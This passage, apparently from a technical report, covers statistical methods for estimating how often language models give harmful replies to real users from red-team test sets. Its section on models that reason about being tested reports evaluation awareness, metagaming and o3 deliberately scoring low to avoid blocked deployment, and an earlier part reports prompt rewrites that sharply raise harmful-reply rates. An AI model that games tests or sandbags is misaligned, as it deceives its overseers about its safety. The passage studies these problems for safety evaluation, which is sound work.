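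The rewrites often changed the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, had about a 1 in 8 million chance of replying harmfully to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 28% chance for one rewrite of that question. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the chance rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with a different rewrite of the same question.

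Those figures come from the most harmful of the 25 rewrites, so they show the range, not the typical change. The models were also small and did not reason before replying, and larger models may be less sensitive to wording. The study also did not compare red teamers' wording with users' wording. It does show that two prompts can match on topic, and even on what they ask for, and still have very different failure rates.

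Angell and colleagues also tested a case where exchangeability holds by design. They split the 7,725 rewrites at random and used 30% as a test set to predict the worst failure probability in the other 70%. The predictions were reliable. Because the split was random, any difference between the two parts, in recorded or unrecorded traits, was due to chance.

### Keeping the prompts that failed

Testers have good reasons to save prompts that cause failures and discard most of the rest. Suppose a red team tries 10,000 prompts and the model fails on 1% of them. The team keeps all 100 failures and a random 5% of the 9,900 passes, which is 495 prompts. The saved set has a failure rate of 100/595, or 16.8%.

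Reweighting on covariates alone can't correct this. Suppose half the candidates are on a topic where the model fails 0.5% of the time and half are on a topic where it fails 1.5% of the time. In the saved set, the rates are 9.1% and 23.3%. Reweighting the topics to equal shares gives 16.2%, hardly better than the unweighted 16.8%. The filter inflated the rate within each topic, and changing the topics' shares doesn't undo that.

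The analyst can't detect the filter from the saved data either. A model that fails on 16.8% of prompts would produce the same table if it were tested on a random sample. Bareinboim and colleagues prove their result for selection on the outcome in this way, by constructing two situations that give identical samples but have different true rates.

The team can recover the true rate if it knows the probability of keeping each kind of prompt. It weights each prompt by 1 divided by that probability, so the 100 failures count once each and the 495 passes count 20 times each. The corrected rate is 100/(100 + 9,900), or 1%.

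More generally, if the team keeps failures with probability a and passes with probability b, the filter multiplies the odds of failure by a/b. Here the true odds are 1 to 99, and multiplying by 20 gives 20 to 99, or a failure rate of 16.8%. Dividing the filtered odds by a/b recovers the true odds, so the team needs to know only that ratio. If the team discarded every pass, b is zero and it can't recover the original rate.

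By the same formula, the filter multiplies the odds of failure in both topics by 20, so the odds are still about three times as high in the second topic after filtering. Saved failures and passes can therefore show which topics are riskier, provided the filter treated all topics alike.

Bareinboim and colleagues note that practitioners often cannot know selection probabilities, as in an earnings survey where people with higher incomes are more likely to report them. Red teams are better placed because they apply the filter themselves and could log it, but the log has to include the number of attempts at each prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B, Angell and colleagues found that 1.6% of 313 harmful requests drew a harmful reply when the model gave only its most likely answer. After 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each request, 74% had drawn at least one. If a tester keeps any prompt that works at least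 once, the chance of keeping a prompt with failure probability p per attempt after k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so calculating the weight requires k.

### Prompts that defeated an earlier model

A developer testing a new model often reuses prompts that made the old one fail. The new model's outcomes did not affect which prompts were chosen, but those prompts may also be more likely to make the new model fail.

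Suppose 200 of 10,000 user messages are difficult in a way that no field records. The old model fails on half of the difficult messages and none of the others, so its failure rate is 1%. The developer saves the 100 failures as a test set. The new model fails on 20% of difficult messages and therefore on 20% of the test set. If it never fails on ordinary messages, its failure rate among users is 0.4%, a fiftieth of its failure rate on the test set.

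Now suppose the new model also fails on 1% of the ordinary messages, none of which caused the old model to fail. That adds 98 failures and raises its failure rate among users to 1.38%, which is worse than the old model's. It still fails on 20% of the test prompts, because the test contains no ordinary messages. The new model therefore looks much safer on the test than the old model, which fails on 100% of the prompts if the developer counts its original replies, or about 50% if it answers them again.

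The developer can correct this by grading the old model's replies, which are in the logs. This gives the old model's result for every logged message, which can be used as a covariate if the test set also includes some messages that the old model passed. In the example, the new model fails on 20% of the old failures and 1.19% of the old passes. Weighting these rates by their shares of the logs gives the correct failure rate, 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 1.19% = 1.38%. The old model's result has to come from the same reply that the developer used to select the prompt, because a fresh reply may pass where the original failed.

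### OpenAI's Challenging Prompts

OpenAI's regular safety tests include a set of this fourth kind, the challenging production conversations mentioned earlier. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call this set Challenging Prompts and compare results on it with what happened after release.

They used four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and nine categories of disallowed content. This gave 27 cases in which one model replaced another and the production failure rate in a category rose or fell. Challenging Prompts predicted the right direction in 7 (54%) of the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replaying logged conversations, the method Williams and colleagues proposed, predicted 12 of the 13 correctly.

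With only 13 predictions, 7 correct is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere between about 25% and 81%. Three of the six misses were for extremism, where the test failure rate was 0.0% for all four models. In production, the extremism rate went from 0.1 per 100,000 replies to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6. Some of that movement may be chance because the events are so rare, but the test could not have detected any of it. In the other three misses, the test and production rates moved in opposite directions. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, for example, the failure rate for sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9% on the test but rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 in production.

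Williams and colleagues also tried to convert the test results into production rates. For each category, they fitted the line

log(production rate) = α × log(test failure rate) + β

to the results for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and then used it to predict the rate for GPT-5.4. Each line has two parameters and only three data points.

| Category | GPT-5.4 test failure rate | Predicted production rate per 100,000 | Actual production rate per 100,000 |
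|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 47.6 | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 12.1 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 53.9 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 18.6 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 6.6 | 12.3 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 23.7 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.7 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.1 | 4.6 |

Seven of the nine predictions were within a factor of about 2.1. The other two were too low by factors of about 16 and 46, and both were for categories in which GPT-5.4 had no test failures. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so Williams and colleagues added half a failure to every count. The three earlier models also had no failures for extremism, so there was almost nothing to fit the line to.

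Transport weights would not have helped with those two categories. A weighted failure rate adds up weight × outcome over the test prompts, so if every outcome is zero, the sum is zero whatever the weights. Extremism failures did appear in the test for the next model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports a score equivalent to a failure rate of 7.5% in that model's system card.

Williams and colleagues calibrated these predictions by relating each category's overall score to past production rates. They used no transport weights and didn't compare individual prompts with logged messages on any covariates, so the results don't show that transport weights fail. The results do count against weighting by topic alone. If test prompts and users' messages on the same topic failed equally often, and the mix of traffic stayed steady, a higher test result would mean a higher production rate. In three of the 13 large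 changes, the opposite happened. Changes in traffic or noise in the test could also explain this, so the evidence is only suggestive.

The data also give reason to doubt that a fixed divisor can correct for a test's difficulty. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) uses one in a test for gender stereotypes. The test has more than 600 prompts that drew high rates of bias from an older model, GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI considers them about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, so it divides the result by 10. But in the violent wrongdoing category of Challenging Prompts, the test failure rate was about 50 times the production rate for GPT-5, 210 times for GPT-5.1, 80 times for GPT-5.2 and 180 times for GPT-5.4, so no single divisor would have worked for all four models.

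### Models that reason about being tested

A model can respond differently to the same request in a test and in deployment if something around the request, such as the system prompt, a file name, or the lack of conversation history, reveals that it is a test. The model's response depends only on its input, so if the entire input is identical in both settings, the chance of failure is too. Exchangeability does not hold when the inputs differ in ways that the covariates don't record and that change the chance of failure.

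Williams and colleagues measured how often GPT-5.2 showed signs of recognizing tests. They compared ordinary ChatGPT traffic with two groups of alignment tests, which check whether a model deceives, sabotages or cheats. Two of the three measures come from the reasoning the model writes out before it replies. Verbalized test awareness means the model states that it is in an alignment test. Metagaming is a broader category, which OpenAI defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario, such as how a grader will score the answer.

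| Measure | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests | Real ChatGPT traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when a separate copy of GPT-5.2 was asked | 99.99% | 100% | 5.38% |
| Verbalized test awareness | 26.80% | 1.20% | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 61.87% | 76.03% | 0.12% |

The 26.80% figure depends heavily on one test about sabotaging a safety evaluation, which supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 samples and had a rate of 43.68%. Eight of the 15 scheming tests had a rate of zero. Williams and colleagues did not report these measures for Challenging Prompts, which come from real conversations and may look more natural. The rates are a reason to be cautious about artificial test scenarios, but they are a poor guide to red-team prompts in general.

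Suppose a model recognizes a share t of test prompts as tests, never fails on those, and would otherwise have failed on them as often as on the rest. The measured failure rate would then be (1 − t) times the true rate. The true rate would be about 1.4 times the measured one if t were 26.8%, and about 4.2 times if t were 76%. Both errors are smaller than the one in the wording example and run in the opposite direction. A red-team set could contain errors of both kinds, and they could partly cancel without anyone knowing.

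Evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes behavior is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link it to more refusals and inflated safety scores, and an experiment in which changing a model's internal representation of being tested changed how often it complied with harmful requests. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that a reasoning model's behavior changes little when it mentions being in a test.

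The direction isn't certain either, because OpenAI found metagaming alongside both good and bad behavior in its o3 model. A model can correctly notice a test but misjudge what the test rewards. In one test, o3 learned that a high score would block its deployment. Between a late stage of its capability training and its release, the share of samples with metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and the share with bad behavior, such as deliberately scoring low, rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

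Counting how often models say they are being tested may also miss much of their awareness. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that a simple linear measure of internal activity could distinguish test prompts from real conversations better than chance in all six open models they studied. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to an honesty test contained no sign of awareness, and the internal measure barely predicted which replies did. The measure may partly reflect subject and format, since the test prompts included math problems and trivia while the real conversations came from WildChat. Even so, a low rate of stated awareness is weak evidence that a model hasn't noticed a test. Heidari and colleagues also cite an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because its rate of stated awareness was high.

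Telling the model that it is in deployment doesn't seem to fix the problem. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told this in their system prompt still often indicated that they were being evaluated, apparently because of how the test prompts were worded.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes between clues in the task and clues in the environment that make a model suspect a test. This helps to identify which clues matter for reweighting. A request to sabotage a power station may look like a test wherever it appears. If a real user sent it, the model would be just as suspicious, and the failure rates in testing and real use would still match. Only clues in the environment, such as fake tools or an empty account, break exchangeability, because real users' messages don't come with them.

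### How large a difference would overturn the result

An analyst can't test exchangeability, but can assume a size for its failure and see whether the conclusion survives. Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences*, define the gap for each covariate profile as

u(X) = E[Y | X, S=1] − E[Y | X, S=0].

The function u(X) is how much more often red-team prompts fail than users' messages with the same covariates. The corrected estimate is the transported failure rate minus the average of u(X) over the log rows. The correction works with weights, an outcome model or a doubly robust estimator, and the analyst doesn't need to know what the unrecorded trait is. In the wording example, u is 17.6 percentage points for dangerous topics, and subtracting it from 20% gives the true rate of 2.4%.

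Suppose a developer will release a model only if its failure rate among users is below 2%, and estimates that rate at 1.275%, as in the earlier three-topic example. For each topic, the table shows what failure rate on users' messages would raise the total to 2% if the estimate were wrong for that topic alone.

| Topic with the gap | Failure rate in the test | Users' failure rate needed to reach 2% |
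|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 1% | 1.76% |
| Health | 5% | 21.1% |
| Dangerous | 20% | Impossible, since even 100% gives a total of only 1.675% |

The conclusion is very sensitive to everyday messages, and dangerous messages alone can't overturn it, although red teams spend most of their effort on them. A developer with a separate limit for dangerous failures would need a separate analysis, where the gap on dangerous topics would matter a great deal.

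Dahabreh and colleagues warn that subtracting a gap suits outcomes without upper or lower limits. Failure rates must lie between 0% and 100%, but assuming a gap of two points in every topic gives a corrected estimate of −0.725%. Assuming a ratio makes more sense for rare failures. If users' messages failed 1.57 times as often as red-team prompts in every topic, the total would reach 2%. Multiplying zero by any ratio still gives zero, so for a category like extremism, with no failures in the test, the analyst has to add an assumed rate.

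Equal gaps cancel out when two models are compared. Test awareness could make the gaps unequal, because models differ in how often they show it. OpenAI found that o3's rate of verbalized awareness on alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during a stretch of training that came before any safety training, so even two versions of the same model could have different gaps.

The analyst still has to decide which gaps are plausible. Dahabreh and colleagues demonstrated their method on two centers from a hepatitis C trial, using data from one to estimate the treatment's effect on platelet counts at the other. They based the range of gaps on how much average counts had varied across all ten centers in the trial. They tried gaps in treatment effects of up to 60 units either way, and the estimated effect changed direction only when the gap passed about 25 to 30 units. When a single number for the gap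 seems too definite, *Sensitivity analysis for transportability in multi-study, multi-outcome settings* (2023) proposes setting upper and lower limits instead. This gives a range of estimates, which may still be enough to show which option is better.

For a language model, the natural source for such a range is the developer's record of past releases, comparing each estimate with the rate that followed. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts predictions give a rough idea of what that record might look like, although they came from calibration. In five of the nine categories, the actual rate for GPT-5.4 was more than 1.57 times the prediction. With a record like that, an estimate of 1.275% would only weakly support a claim that the true rate is below 2%.

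## When users' prompts have few or no counterparts in the test set

Reweighting changes how much each test prompt counts, but it can't add prompts missing from the test set. The overlap assumption sometimes fails because some profiles found among users never occur in the test. More often it nearly fails, and a few test prompts have to represent most of the traffic.

### Absent by design or by chance

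Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, distinguish profiles a study could never contain from profiles it happened to miss. If a red team writes only single messages, its test cannot include a message from the tenth turn of a conversation, and even unlimited data of this kind would not reveal the failure rate for such messages.

Suppose instead that the red team's procedure produces a Portuguese health question once in every 1,000 prompts on average. A test of 1,000 prompts would have a 37% chance of containing none. More prompts would fix this, and a statistical model that uses results from similar profiles might too.

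The empty cell looks the same in both cases, so the analyst has to find out how the red team worked. Software settings can also hide an empty cell. Zivich and colleagues tried a random forest, a classifier that sorts rows into small groups, on a table with one empty cell. When each group had to contain at least ten rows, the forest's probabilities were close to those of a logistic regression, but when the minimum was five, the calculation ended in a division by zero.

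If a feature never varies within the test, recording it can't show how results would change for users who differ on it. Huang (2024), in *Overlap Violations in External Validity*, gives the example of a cash-grant experiment in northern Uganda. Everyone in it had completed a grant application and so had some initiative. Even a perfect measure of initiative couldn't show how the grants would affect people without it. In the same way, if every red-team conversation runs on a new account, adding account age to the covariates shows that the test lacks older accounts, but the results for those accounts remain unknown.

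To look for gaps, analysts usually estimate each row's probability of coming from the test, then compare the distribution of these probabilities in the test and the logs. *Estimating the Effect of a Low Nicotine Standard on Smoking Behavior* (2026) does this for smoking trials and their target population, and checks that the trials' distribution covers the target's whole range. With red-team data, it is important to plot the log rows too, because the weights can look normal even when there is a gap. If a user profile has no counterpart in the test, there is no test prompt to receive a large weight. Dahabreh and colleagues recommend this check even for analysts who use only an outcome model, and treat probabilities near zero as a warning. If the logs have a million rows and the test has 1,000, every probability will be small, so comparing the two sources is more useful than applying a fixed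 cutoff.

An average weight below 1 is another sign that some users' messages have no counterpart in the test set. When the analyst calculates weights by counting, the average equals the share of traffic that the test covers, so it is 0.9 if 10% of messages have no counterpart. The analyst has to check the average before normalizing the weights, because normalizing forces it to 1.

### How many prompts the test is worth

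The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted prompts that would give about the same precision as the weighted sample:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

With equal weights, this is the number of prompts. Multiplying every weight by the same constant changes nothing (*Logistic Regression Equivalent Weights for Survey Inference*, 2026).

In the three-topic example, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to

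100 × 9.5² + 300 × 0.15² + 600 × 0.0083² ≈ 9,032.

The 1,000 prompts therefore have an effective sample size of 1,000² / 9,032, or about 111. Nearly all of it comes from the 100 everyday prompts. Adding 10,000 dangerous prompts would leave it at 111, while adding 100 everyday prompts would raise it to 221.

The standard error is about 0.95 percentage points, which is large for an estimate of 1.275%. About three quarters of that estimate comes from a single failure on an everyday prompt. The usual interval of two standard errors either side would extend below zero. An exact 95% interval for one failure in 100 everyday prompts runs from 0.03% to 5.4%. Even if the rates for the other two topics were exactly right, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 0.35% to 5.5%.

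A simple random sample of 111 messages would have a standard error of 1.07 points, not 0.95. The standard errors differ because the effective sample size is calculated without the outcomes. The derivation in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) treats the spread of outcomes as unrelated to the weights, but here the most heavily weighted prompts have the least variable outcomes. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) warns that leaving out the outcomes can introduce a substantial error, and that the effective sample size becomes unreliable when the weights have a heavy tail. It can then be far too high, because the sample may not include the prompts that would have had the largest weights.

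Weighting also makes estimates less precise in real studies. The Ugandan experiment had 2,005 participants, and the grants raised vocational training by 337 hours, with a standard error of 16. When Huang weighted the results to represent the rest of northern Uganda, the estimate fell to 207 hours and the standard error rose to 68.

The formula also assumes that prompts are independent. A tester who finds a trick tends to reuse it, so that tester's prompts often fail or pass together. Kaur corrects for this kind of clustering with the design effect,

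1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the average number of prompts in a group and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group. Kaur applies it to prompts built from the same template, but it works equally well for prompts by the same tester. Suppose four testers wrote 25 everyday prompts each and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 3.4, which cuts the effective sample size from 111 to about 33 and raises the standard error to about 1.7 points. If a tester adapts each prompt to the model's last reply, Kaur counts the whole series of attempts as one trial.

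### More covariates, less overlap

Exchangeability gives analysts a reason to record as many fields as possible. But each new field divides the data into finer profiles, which makes some more likely to occur in only one source. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, argue that researchers underestimate this problem.

Suppose every field is a yes-or-no question, the fields are unrelated, and the answer is yes for 60% of test prompts and 40% of users' messages. No single field looks alarming. Yet the effective sample size of 1,000 prompts shrinks quickly as fields are added:

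| Number of fields | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 1 | 857 |
| 10 | 214 |
| 20 | 46 |
| 30 | 10 |

D'Amour and colleagues also connect overlap to how well a classifier can separate the sources. Suppose the probability that a row comes from the test is between η and 1 − η for every profile. Then no classifier using those fields can have an accuracy above 1 − η. If a classifier is 99.9% accurate, η is at most 0.001.

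Transport weighting needs only half of this condition, because only users' messages must have counterparts in the test set. At least a share η of the rows that a classifier labels as real traffic must therefore be test prompts.

A language model that labels conversations as tests or real use is in effect estimating the source indicator S. Williams and colleagues ran such a detector on scheming tests, reward-hacking tests and four groups of capability tests. In each of the six groups, it labeled between 98.9% and 100% of trajectories as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of production conversations. The lowest rate was on a private question-answering test, where it labeled only four of 360 trajectories as real use. If the detector's label were the only covariate, those four would have to represent 94.6% of traffic, and the effective sample size of the 360 trajectories would be about 4.5.

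These figures probably overstate the problem for red-team data. The detector read whole trajectories, including the model's replies, whereas transport weights should use only what is known before the reply. The figures also cover capability tests, such as competition mathematics and coding problems, which nobody would use to estimate how often users receive harmful replies. The detector also relied largely on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. If a cue has no effect on failure, the analyst can leave it out of the weights, and overlap may still hold on the fields that do affect failure.

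Kaur's comparison is closer to red teaming. Kaur measured how similar 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations, were to the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. On two measures of text similarity, benchmark prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 with each other but about 0.06 with the real queries. As Kaur points out, the queries represent ordinary use, so the benchmarks could still be close to what real attackers send. An average similarity also can't show whether each kind of user message has at least one counterpart.

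Evaluators can build some overlap with real use into a test. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, researchers took tasks from their own staff's coding sessions and ran them in a realistic simulated environment. The models could barely distinguish the simulated sessions from the originals, with the best model right 62% of the time. But sabotage tests run in the same environment still looked more like tests to the models than real sessions did.

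In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had a copy of the tested model criticize each simulated message so that the simulator could make it more realistic. They then asked the model whether a simulated or a real transcript looked more realistic. Across four recent models, the model chose the simulated transcript in 1% to 14% of comparisons before the change and 6% to 26% after it. A rate of 50% would mean that the model couldn't tell them apart. The comparisons used only 40 real transcripts, 20 from WildChat and 20 from coding sessions, so the exact rates may not hold for other traffic. The revised tests also followed their intended scenarios less closely.

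### What each remedy costs

The best remedy is to write the missing prompts, which is usually easier for a red team than recruiting new kinds of patients is for a medical trial. When the team can't write them, the analyst can change the weights, the population or the model. The table shows several choices applied to the three-topic test.

| Method | Everyday share of weighted sample | Estimated failure rate | Effective sample size |
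|---|---|---|---|
| Full transport weights | 95% | 1.275% | 111 |
| Everyday weight capped at 3 | 86% | 1.79% | 135 |
| Overlap weights | 67% | 2.86% | 208 |
| Everyday messages dropped | 0% | 6.5% | 368 |
| No weights | 10% | 13.6% | 1,000 |

Capping limits the largest weights, while trimming removes users whose profiles are too rare in the test. Both make the weights more equal, but Dahabreh and colleagues warn that they also change the quantity being estimated. Trimming everyday messages more than triples the effective sample size, but the 6.5% estimate then describes only 5% of traffic. Capping barely improves precision here, and it raises the estimate by half a percentage point because it gives the safest messages too little weight.

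**Overlap weights** emphasize profiles that are reasonably common in both sources, rather than dropping any. Each test prompt gets a weight equal to the probability that a row with its profile comes from the logs. With equally large samples from the two sources, as in the table, the weighted population is 67% everyday, 29% health and 4% dangerous messages, which matches neither the test nor the traffic. Barnard, Huling and Wolfson (2025) say in *Partially Retargeted Balancing Weights for Causal Effect Estimation Under Positivity Violations* that such estimates can be precise and still fail to answer the original research question.

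Without overlap between the logs and the test set, entropy balancing and other balancing-weight methods may find no weights that match the logs' averages. For example, if users' messages come at the sixth turn on average and the longest red-team conversation has four turns, no positive weights can raise the test set's average to six. The analyst can accept an approximate match, but the remaining difference can bias the estimate.

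To compare two treatments, Barnard and colleagues propose weights that match the target population on some fields and only match the treatment groups to each other on the rest. The estimate is still right for the target population if the fields matched to it include everything that changes the treatment effect. When two models answer the same prompts, the groups already match, so the analyst would need to match the logs only on fields that change the gap between the models' failure rates. This doesn't help with estimating a single model's failure rate, because every field that predicts failure then matters.

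An analyst can also drop the covariate that causes the gap, such as conversation length. This keeps all users in the target population but assumes that the covariate makes no difference to failure. Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023) tested this approach in *Transportability without positivity*, using a trial that texted people an offer of either a home kit for sexually transmitted infections or a walk-in test. They removed the women from the trial data, then estimated the benefit of offering kits at a simulated clinic where 57% of patients were women. Restricting the target to men and leaving out gender each overestimated the benefit, because the kits worked better for men.

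**Extrapolation** uses an outcome model, fitted to the prompts that do exist, to predict failures for the missing profiles. The estimate can still cover all users' prompts, but part of it now depends on the model's assumptions. This is more reasonable for a profile missed by chance, with similar prompts on either side, than for a whole type of conversation that the red team never tried.

Zivich and colleagues suggest adding outside information about the missing group, with a range for its uncertainty. In their example, accurate information about women brought the estimate close to the full trial's result, though less precise. Inaccurate information led to an overestimate. They argue that this approach assumes less than it seems to, because both simpler methods in effect assume with certainty that the missing group is no different. A developer without data on long conversations could use an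 older model's results to estimate how much failure rates rise with length.

**Bounds.** Without any outside information, the analyst can assume that the missing messages never fail or always fail. If the test covers 90% of traffic with an estimated failure rate of 1.275%, the overall rate is between 1.1% and 11.1%. Huang explains that the bias from leaving a group out depends on its size and how different it is. For a failure rate,

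true rate − covered rate = missing share × (missing group's rate − covered rate).

If the release limit is a 2% failure rate, the missing 10% of messages would have to fail 8.5% of the time, 6.7 times as often as the rest, for the overall rate to reach it. The developer can consider whether that is plausible.

Lu and Basu (2024), in *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population*, did a similar analysis for a trial of two treatments for opioid addiction. Of 166,270 patients in the target population, the trial's rules excluded 2%, and another 8% had extreme weights. For the other 90%, methadone raised the share of patients who completed treatment by 24.9 percentage points compared with buprenorphine. Methadone would still have the higher completion rate overall even if the effect in the remaining 10% were four times as large in the opposite direction. Few red-team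 results are likely to be this robust, because a small group can change the total much more easily when the failure rate is near 1%.

### When the test finds no failures

If failures are rare, a test with no failures may say little even when overlap is perfect. Kaur compares two hypotheses, that the true failure rate is an unacceptable p or an acceptable rp, where r is less than 1. A clean result on n independent prompts multiplies the odds of the unacceptable rate by [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ. To multiply them by τ or less, the test needs

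n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)] ≈ −ln τ / [p(1 − r)].

Suppose a developer wants a clean result to cut the odds of a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, relative to 1 in 2,000, to a tenth of what they were. Then p = 0.001, r = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, which requires 4,602 prompts. AdvBench has 520, and a clean result on those would multiply the odds by only 0.77. The developer can choose τ by comparing how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and both failure rates start out equally likely, τ should be 0.01 and the test needs 9,204 prompts.

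The number of prompts required is inversely proportional to the failure rate. With τ = 0.1, distinguishing GPT-5.4's extremism rate of 4.6 per 100,000 replies from half that rate would take about 100,000 independent prompts that represent real traffic.

A test with no failures in n prompts still gives a 95% upper limit on the failure rate of about 3/n, or 0.57% for AdvBench. For a weighted test, this limit can be too low. If the model had failed on none of the 1,000 prompts in the three-topic example, the weighted estimate and its standard error would both be zero, and treating the prompts as a random sample of traffic would give an upper limit of 0.3%. But only 100 of those prompts were everyday ones, so the limit for everyday messages is 2.95%. Because everyday messages make up 95% of traffic, the overall rate could be 2.8% even if the model never failed on the other two topics. Kaur advises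 against putting an effective sample size into the exact formula for these limits, because that formula requires a whole number of independent trials.

Skilled red teaming can provide much stronger evidence from fewer trials about whether an expert can make a model fail, but it doesn't estimate how often ordinary users will. In an illustration by Kaur, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so one failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. A passive test would need roughly 4,400 clean prompts to match this at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. The developer has to measure the 90% on a model known to be unsafe, and Kaur says laboratories almost never report that measurement.

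## Why log fields are missing and what that does to the weights

Deployment logs have gaps, as the test set does. Gaps in the logs distort the numerator of the transport weight, P(x | S=0), which is how common each covariate profile is among users. The term "missing data" covers three problems that need different treatment.

| Problem | Example | What the analyst still has |
|---|---|---|
| Blank cells | Account type is blank in 8% of log rows | The other fields in those rows, and the rows with no blanks |
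| Absent field | The red team recorded the turn number but the logs did not | The field's relation to other fields, in one source only |
| Absent conversations | The log leaves out everyone who opted out of training | At most a count of what is missing |

Multiple imputation is a method for filling blank cells. It estimates from the complete rows how a field relates to the others, then uses that relation to fill the gaps. A source that lacks the field entirely has no complete rows to estimate from, and there is no row to fill when a conversation is missing from the logs.

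In *Causal effect on a target population*, Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023) faced two of these problems when they applied results from a trial of a brain-injury drug to patients in a French trauma registry. The registry had many blank cells, which they filled by multiple imputation. The data also lacked the time from injury to treatment, and earlier research had found the drug about 10% less effective for every 20 minutes of delay. They calculated how large the error from lacking that field would be under a range of assumptions.

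### How developers' policies create gaps

Some fields are missing because nobody collects them. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, a set of public usage statistics updated in October 2026, says the company doesn't ask for users' gender but infers it from their first names. OpenAI uses a name only if more than 95% of people with it are of one gender, so the gender field for a user called Robin would probably be blank. Users report their own ages, and the age statistics leave out anyone who hasn't.

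OpenAI infers other fields. It takes location from the user's IP address, so the location may be wrong for anyone using a VPN. According to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, a small model, GPT-5 mini, assigns the topic after reading up to ten earlier messages, each cut off at 5,000 characters. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* sets each user's language to the one they write in most often. A bilingual user's Spanish health question could therefore count as English, while a red team would label it Spanish. Imputation can't correct these errors because the fields aren't blank.

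Retention rules remove whole conversations and can also remove fields from the ones that are kept. OpenAI deletes chats within 30 days of a user clearing them, unless it needs them for security or legal reasons or has already de-identified them and cut the link to the account. An analyst can't look up the account type for a de-identified chat, so account fields are lost unless someone copied them over beforehand.

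If a user allows training on their chats, Anthropic may keep them in de-identified form for up to five years. When announced, this rule covered only new or resumed chats (Anthropic, 2025), so it doesn't apply to old chats that nobody reopened. If the user declines, Anthropic keeps chats for up to 30 days, but it can keep a chat flagged for a policy violation for up to two years.

These rules could distort a sample drawn from all stored chats. Suppose half of all users decline training and the provider flags 1 in 1,000 chats in both groups. Of a million chats, 500,500 would remain in storage after two months, made up of all 500,000 from users who allow training and 500 flagged chats from everyone else. The flagged share would double from 0.1% to about 0.2% with no change in behavior. The analyst can avoid this by sampling only from users who allow training, but the results would then describe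 only those users.

Opt-outs have a similar exception. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that if an opted-out user gives a reply a thumbs up or down, the company may train on the entire conversation. A log built from everything available for training would therefore include opted-out users only through conversations they rated, which probably contain a disproportionate share of very bad and very good replies. For linked teen accounts, a parent may control the setting, so whether a teenager appears in the log can depend on the parent's choice.

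### Three mechanisms, defined for each source

Whether an analyst can correct for a missing field depends on why it is missing. Statisticians distinguish three mechanisms that produce missing data. With two data sources, the analyst has to identify the mechanism in each one separately.

| Mechanism | Evaluation sample (S = 1) | Logs (S = 0) | Example in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Every prompt has the same chance of a blank | Every row has the same chance of a blank | A server fault wipes the account type from a random 2% of rows |
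| Missing at random | The chance depends only on observed fields and the grade Y | The chance depends only on observed fields | A language detector skips very short messages, and the log records every message's length |
| Missing not at random | The chance still depends on the missing value, or on something else unobserved | The same | Teenagers withhold their age more often than adults whose records are otherwise identical |

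Only the red-team results have grades, because the new model hasn't answered the logged messages. An analyst can therefore see whether the red team left more blanks on prompts that passed, and allow for it. The same check isn't possible in the logs if blanks are more common on messages the new model would fail on and no recorded field explains why.

The missingness mechanism can easily differ between sources because different people and programs fill in the fields. A tester has more reason to complete the form carefully after finding a failure than after a pass. A user may skip an age question for privacy, and a provider's software may fail on long or unusual messages. Finding that blanks are harmless in one source is therefore no evidence that they are harmless in the other. The data alone can't distinguish missing at random from missing not at random, because the difference depends on the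 missing values themselves. The best evidence for which one applies is usually the logging code or the form that testers filled in.

### What dropping incomplete rows does

The simplest way to handle a blank cell is to drop its row, which statisticians call complete-case analysis. How this affects a transported failure rate depends on which data source the dropped rows come from.

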